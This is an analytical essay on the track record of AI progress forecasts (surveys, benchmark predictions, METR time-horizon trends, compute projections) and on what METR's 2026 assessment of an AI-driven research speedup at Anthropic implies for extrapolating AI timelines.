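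Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by roughly one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. This is a good result for extrapolation but weak evidence about AI in particular, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a simple rule does well on such questions. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the four AI questions.

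### The survey for 2025

By late 2024, forecasters had much more data. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered at least some questions, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual outcomes.

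| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
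| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than those of 2021. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecast for FrontierMath was partly lucky, though, because it combined two errors that largely canceled out. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percent below the final result, and the median afterward was about 10 percent above it.

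The worst benchmark forecast, for Cybench, seems to have come partly from ignoring the trend. Among the few dozen people who explained their answers, many who forecast low scores argued that the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, possibly because some of the benchmark's problems were faulty. Epoch AI doubted that these were holding scores down, because it estimated the error rate at 5 to 10 percent and 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's later audit suggested that faulty tests could keep a model from scoring above about 84 percent unless it had memorized answers, in which case the median forecast of 88 percent was out of reach. Memorization could also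 explain how models had solved 87 percent of the problems.

The most striking miss was on revenue, where even people who extended a trend guessed too low. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple. The survey's starting point of $4.7 billion relied on an old figure for OpenAI, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

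Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

Some respondents gave an 80 percent interval, a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks combined, about 81 percent of these intervals contained it, close to the ideal of 80 percent. For revenue, only 58 percent did. The benchmark figure covers 684 intervals but only five outcomes, so one surprising result could have changed it considerably.

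### Forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, assumed that existing trends would speed up. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario's progress took about 18 months. With more data in July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, or 16 months. The estimate depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent even in the first analysis. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

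Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described a similar disappointment in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had seen fairly good arguments that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was still about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, so simply extrapolating the long-run trend would have underestimated it. Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour mark about six months after GPT-5's release.

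Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies somewhat overestimated it. What they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and 18, a large relative error over so short a period. Todd also graded his own article from March 2025. He had correctly predicted that the four main sources of progress would all keep working, but his numbers for a continued trend were too low.

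### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, several news reports suggested that AI progress was slowing. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference audience that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power kept growing while the supply of text on the internet did not.

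The psychologist Gary Marcus made a much broader claim. He had argued in a March 2022 essay that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and in November 2024 he took the reports as confirmation that large language models had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no wall.

If the broad claim meant that language models would no longer improve quickly, it was wrong within weeks. Before the end of December, o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score twelvefold. The Cybench record rose from 35 to 82 percent in 2025, and the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about twice as fast after reasoning models arrived as it had before. Marcus could reply that reasoning training and tools are the kind of additions he thought pure scaling needed. That reply makes his claim easier to reconcile with the results, but it also means the claim was little help in predicting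 how fast the whole system would improve.

The claim about pretraining did better. Orion came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it only matched o1-mini, a small reasoning model that was five months older. Six months later, Greenblatt noted that there had been several training runs much larger than GPT-4's but no very large jumps in ability. Most of the gains in those months seem to have come from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each answer, as one would expect from Sutskever's argument.

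Pretraining still helped, however. Todd counts it among the four sources of progress that were still working in October 2026, and models without reasoning training gained about 11 points on the index in the year to February 2025. Nobody outside the companies can separate the effects cleanly, since each new model also had better data and more training after pretraining. A clean test would compare models of increasing size trained with the same recipe, but companies haven't published one at this scale.

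The scaling law could also have held despite the disappointment with Orion. In the corrected version of the 2022 formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute reduces the loss by less than 3 percent. Because such a law predicts diminishing returns, developers could get exactly the loss they expected and still find the product unimpressive for its price. The reports therefore showed that some companies had expected more from the trend in loss, but not that the trend had ended.

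A forecast that a trend will end is more useful if it gives a cause and a date. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argues that time horizons will probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. METR's November figure still showed growth of about tenfold a year, but the forecast period has another year left.

Forecasts that a trend will end can also be right. Anyone who predicted in 2018 that training compute would soon stop doubling every 3.4 months was right almost immediately, and could have cited limits on spending as the reason.

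### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

All these forecasts concern tasks that someone had already turned into a benchmark or a number. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters make a worse mistake when they assume that future AI will do the same things as present AI, only better. He gives several examples:

- In 2013, the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne argued that computers could do only what a programmer could specify as rules. Deep learning soon produced systems whose internal rules nobody had written or fully understood.
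- In the late 2010s, economists described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, which fitted the image classifiers of the time but not the systems that now write text and software.
- A table of AI abilities that Andrew Ng published in 2016 left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of them central by 2025.
- In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20 percent) by the share of it worth automating (23 percent) and the cost saving (about 15 percent). Erdil objects that the first figure assumes AI will gain no new abilities in a decade.

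The first three are good examples of the mistake, but Acemoglu's forecast runs until 2034, so it can't count as a failure yet. Frey and Osborne also got something right. They expected computers to do best where success is easy to measure, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks, though because reinforcement learning needs a score, not because programmers write the rules.

Erdil thinks trend lines are often the more reliable guide to how quickly AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't yet do, he prefers to reason from the difficulty of the task, using the human brain as proof that a certain amount of compute and data is enough. The resolved benchmark forecasts support the first half of this view. Forecasts for the MATH benchmark missed by a wide margin when the best score was 7 percent, which gave very little information about when rapid improvement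 would begin. Forecasters did much better in 2025, when most of the tests were already partly solved.

Much less evidence supports Erdil's alternative. His best-known example is Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029. That date hasn't arrived, so it is too early to count the prediction as a success for the method.

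### How much independent evidence there is

This record contains less independent evidence than the number of forecasters suggests. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey were mostly answering the same handful of questions about a single year, and the five benchmarks tend to rise together. MATH and MMLU appeared both in Steinhardt's forecasts and in the 2022 tournament. Some of the people overlap too. Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey, and the AI Futures Project helped write up the survey's results and also graded its own scenario.

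The forecasters also chose to take part. The AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their forecasts can't represent those of AI researchers in general. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy also had almost no relation to views on long-term risks. Accurate predictions of next year's scores are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the next twenty years.

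The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own predictions. It counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, a success rate of 53 percent if partial hits are excluded. For its ten predictions from 2025, it counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Giving half credit for partial hits raises the 2025 success rate from 20 percent to 45, so the result depends more on judgment calls than on clear cases. The predictions were also mostly of specific, unlikely events, so none of these figures measures how often extrapolating trends succeeds.

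The record shows that people who extend AI trends are not always too optimistic. It can't show how often they will be right, because every AI outcome here came from the same few years, when companies kept spending much more on compute. Anyone whose forecasts were a little higher than average would have looked skilled in that period, even without special insight.

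## What this means for extrapolating AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. In the simplest kind, a forecaster takes a measure that has been growing steadily, chooses a value to represent that ability, and calculates when the trend will reach it. The date depends on the starting value, the target, the growth rate and the assumption that this rate will last. Much of the disagreement between current forecasts is about that last assumption.

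### From five hours to a month

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes on METR's revised task set. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long, so the horizon has to double about five times to reach a month. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take about eight and a half doublings. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave three doubling times, depending on which models the fit included. The table shows the dates each one implies for a work-month and a work-year.

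| Models included | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The dates for a work-month are 17 months apart, and those for a work-year are 30 months apart. An error in the slope matters more the further ahead the target is, as it did in the cost forecasts for other technologies.

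Later measurements suggest that the slowest of the three rates was too slow. The Opus 4.6 estimate that Cotra quotes is too imprecise to help, since it ranges from no improvement on Opus 4.5 to a twelvefold one. GPT-6 Astra, from September, is more informative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that the model can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The three rates would have put a 40-hour horizon in June 2027, December 2026 and August 2026, so September falls between the dates from the two faster rates. This is only a rough test, because "about a work week" is imprecise and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

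If the trend starts from 40 hours in September 2026, the work-month is about two doublings away. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found in November, the trend would reach it around the end of April 2027. At the old doubling time of 196 days, it would do so in late October. The choice of doubling time now changes the date by six months instead of 17, mainly because fewer doublings remain.

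A forecast date depends on the target as much as on the rate. In early 2026, the best model's 80% horizon was about an hour. At 131 days per doubling, it would reach 167 hours around the end of September 2028, a year later than the 50% horizon. Real work adds a further delay. Naam estimated that the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI was 33 times shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that ratio stayed fixed, it would add five doublings, or 15 to 32 months depending on the rate. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam thinks it is, the delay would grow too.

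A model with a work-month horizon would not necessarily be able to do a month's work in every job. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and most of its own tasks are well-specified problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Extrapolating the trend gives an estimate of when models will reach a given horizon on those tasks. Forecasting something else, such as the automation of AI research, requires a further argument that connects it to performance on those tasks.

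### Putting a date on the slowdown

One way to allow for a break is to assume that fast growth will continue until some date and then give way to a slower rate. Epoch AI did this in a projection of training compute that starts from 2022. Compute had been doubling about every six months, compared with about every 20 months before 2010. The projection considered three scenarios for how long the fast rate could last:

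| Scenario | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware improves slowly | 8 years | 75% |
| Hardware improves moderately | 12 years | 20% |
| Hardware improves quickly | 18 years | 5% |

The weights are judgments, not measurements. The change between rates is gradual. In year t, growth is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast rate is

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

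where R is the scenario's slowdown date. The weight starts at 1, falls to 0.61 at the slowdown date and to 0.14 after twice as long.

Epoch AI then compared the projected compute with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors", six biology-based estimates of the compute needed to train an AI that would transform the economy. The projection reaches the median anchor, about 10^34.4 operations, in August 2046, with a 95 percent range of June 2039 to July 2060. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would reach that anchor around 2039, so allowing for a slowdown adds about seven years.

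The choice of anchor matters far more. The projection passes the lowest anchor in August 2030 and the highest in May 2072. That 42-year spread comes entirely from uncertainty about how much compute is enough, which compute trends cannot reduce.

For 2025, the projection put the largest training run at about 8 × 10^25 operations, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, more than three times the upper limit. Epoch AI had described its results as projections of past trends, not predictions, and left out algorithmic progress, which would bring the dates forward.

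The same method works for time horizons. Suppose the horizon starts at GPT-6 Astra's level and doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2026, then every 196 days. It would reach a work-month around the start of August 2027, three months later than without the slowdown, and a work-year in July 2029 instead of May 2028. A slowdown that begins soon therefore hardly changes a forecast for next year but can considerably delay a more distant one.

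### Judging a trend by its age

Choosing a slowdown date requires some idea of what will cause the slowdown. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that requires only the trend's age. Suppose we come across something at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If it is T years old, it will last at least t more years only if that share is less than T/(T + t), so

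chance of lasting t more years = T/(T + t)

This rule is Lindy's law stated as a chance of survival. Gott's example was the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. The rule gave an even chance that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

| Age of the trend | Lasts 1 more year | Lasts 3 more years | Lasts 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
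| 6 years | 86% | 67% | 55% |
| 2 years | 67% | 40% | 29% |
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 17% |

The rule helps correct the habit of fitting a line to two years of data and extending it for ten. But the start date still matters. At the end of 2026, METR's trend is nearly eight years old if counted from 2019 and less than three if counted from 2024.

Gott's rule also ignores everything we know besides how long something has lasted. The physicist Carlton Caves illustrated this by offering to bet Gott that a group of old dogs would not live to twice their current ages, which the rule treats as an even bet. Similarly, frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year for about six years, so the rule implies a 50 percent chance that this growth will last another six. If training costs kept rising at their recent rate, a training run would then cost about 1,800 times as much as today's. Given the size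 of companies' budgets, the chance of six more years of this growth should be much lower.

The rule is also too optimistic about trends that people noticed only after a good run. It covers whether a trend will end, but not what will replace it. The largest recorded changes in METR's trend and the Epoch Capabilities Index were accelerations, so someone who used the rule only to push predicted dates later would have misread the rule.

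### Is the pace since 2024 temporary?

The early 2026 forecast that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 depended on reinforcement learning having started from a very low base. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a training run's compute, two tenfold increases bring it about level with pretraining, after which it can't keep growing that fast. On this view, the faster growth since 2024 was a one-time catch-up, like the one in training compute in the early 2010s.

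A temporary speed-up would still have a lasting effect. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons would be about ten times longer than otherwise. Returning to the old growth rate would not undo this, so even a forecaster who expects a slowdown should start from the current level.

The timing of the acceleration only partly fits the explanation. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so the change was gradual rather than sudden. Part of the acceleration may also come from the unevenness that Fithian found in the scale.

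In 2026, the debate turned to whether progress was speeding up again. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April, was about on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably gives more weight to coding and agentic work, it made about six months of progress in two months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations. The result could be a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The company could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. Mythos's price, which was roughly five times higher, suggested this. The model could have learned general skills that make longer tasks progressively easier. Or AI could already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible at the time.

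If longer horizons come from general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, they would grow faster than exponentially, since an agent that can apply those skills over several weeks might also manage several months. One reader replied that junior programmers who become good at projects lasting weeks don't automatically become good at running ones that last years. Experience with people supports the reader but doesn't settle the question for AI.

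So far, the predicted slowdown has not appeared in METR's data. The new tasks make it hard to compare the November figure precisely with earlier ones, but a return to 196 days would be easy to notice. Reinforcement learning had also caught up with pretraining in Grok 4 by July 2025, which is evidence against the theory that reinforcement learning's low starting point explains most of the acceleration. The slowdown could still come in 2027, and the best current evidence for it is the slow growth of the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data.

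### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important new evidence comes from METR's study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

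METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline already includes the acceleration of 2024, so this would be a second speedup. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

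| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Changing those assumptions produced the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range therefore describes more fairly what the index can show. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow before late 2025, which could make the later growth look faster by comparison.

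METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speedup is an artifact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the unreleased models made this argument harder to maintain and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Outside forecasters don't have access to the unreleased models, so they can't repeat the analysis.

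METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Outsiders can't check that 80 percent because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, so the redactions don't suggest that the conclusions are wrong. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the claim that matters most to a timeline, that AI is causing the speedup and will continue to.

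Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a speedup due to AI of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. The same calculation with the 1.4 figure gives 1.3 times, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The assessment was therefore either a shock or roughly in line with earlier forecasts, depending on which of METR's figures one uses.

### How feedback changes an extrapolation

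An ordinary extrapolation assumes that whatever drives a trend doesn't depend on how far the trend has gone. If AI speeds up AI research, that assumption fails. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out a simple model of how this might work.

In her model, capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute three units, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms contributed two-thirds of the original growth, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

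Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labor × experimental compute)

so tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. She therefore guesses that AI must now be giving each researcher the equivalent of about ten times as much working time.

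In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of about 12 times. The polls are weak evidence, though they fit Cotra's figure well. In an earlier METR study, software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Greenblatt thought the true figure was about 1.6. If they exaggerated by the same factor in October, the true gain would be nearly fivefold. In Cotra's model, that would speed up overall progress by about 1.6 to 1.8 times, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find.

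Feedback could make progress faster than a straight-line forecast, because better models speed up the work on their successors. But it could also make the recent pace harder to sustain. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the gain from AI has to keep increasing just to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it stopped increasing, progress would slow even if AI still helped a great deal.

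These possibilities end up far apart even when the doubling time changes only slightly. The table starts with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and each doubling is 10 percent shorter or longer than the last.

| Each doubling takes | Three doublings | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 10 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| The same time | 11 months | 18 months | 36 months |
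| 10% more time | 12 months | 22 months | 57 months |

After most of a year, the three cases differ by only about two months, far too little to distinguish with METR's measurements. By the tenth doubling, they differ by almost three years. In the first row, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within 36 months, which is impossible. Some limit would have to intervene, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

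*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Companies could also choose to slow down, and no trend line includes such a decision. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

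### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week of METR's assessment. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The update defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's most aggressive forecaster, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

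They reached similar dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

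This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's data, so an error in either would affect several of them. The first three also leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they could be too slow if the recent pace lasts and too fast if it doesn't.

The last method deserves particular caution. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the project's model had given less than a 4 percent chance to an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times by November 2026. The team kept the few simulated histories in which it happened and looked at what came next. This selects the wrong histories if the true speedup is 1.3. Even if it is 1.7, the model's poor forecast suggests a flaw in its structure or settings, which the team could not identify. The February date moved later when the team also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May. According to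 METR's February progress report, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the model early in the year, so that version also predates this evidence.

Todd's forecast in the spring depended unusually clearly on a trend. He expected something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, in three to four years if existing trends continued and in one to two years if they accelerated.

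Ege Erdil expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that a feedback loop would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. They differ far less on this question than their headline dates suggest, partly because a median doesn't show how much probability a forecaster gives to early dates.

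A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 gave the latest dates. The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

These dates are hard to reconcile with METR's trend, even at its slowest. At 196 days per doubling, the time horizon would double about 37 times between the end of 2026 and 2047, which would multiply it by more than 100 billion. The typical panelist must therefore expect either that the trend will slow drastically or stop, or that long horizons on well-specified tasks will be of limited use in many occupations. The milestone is also demanding, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it, whereas the AI Futures Project's milestone concerns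 only AI research. The panel also answered before METR's assessment, so its members could not take the new evidence into account.
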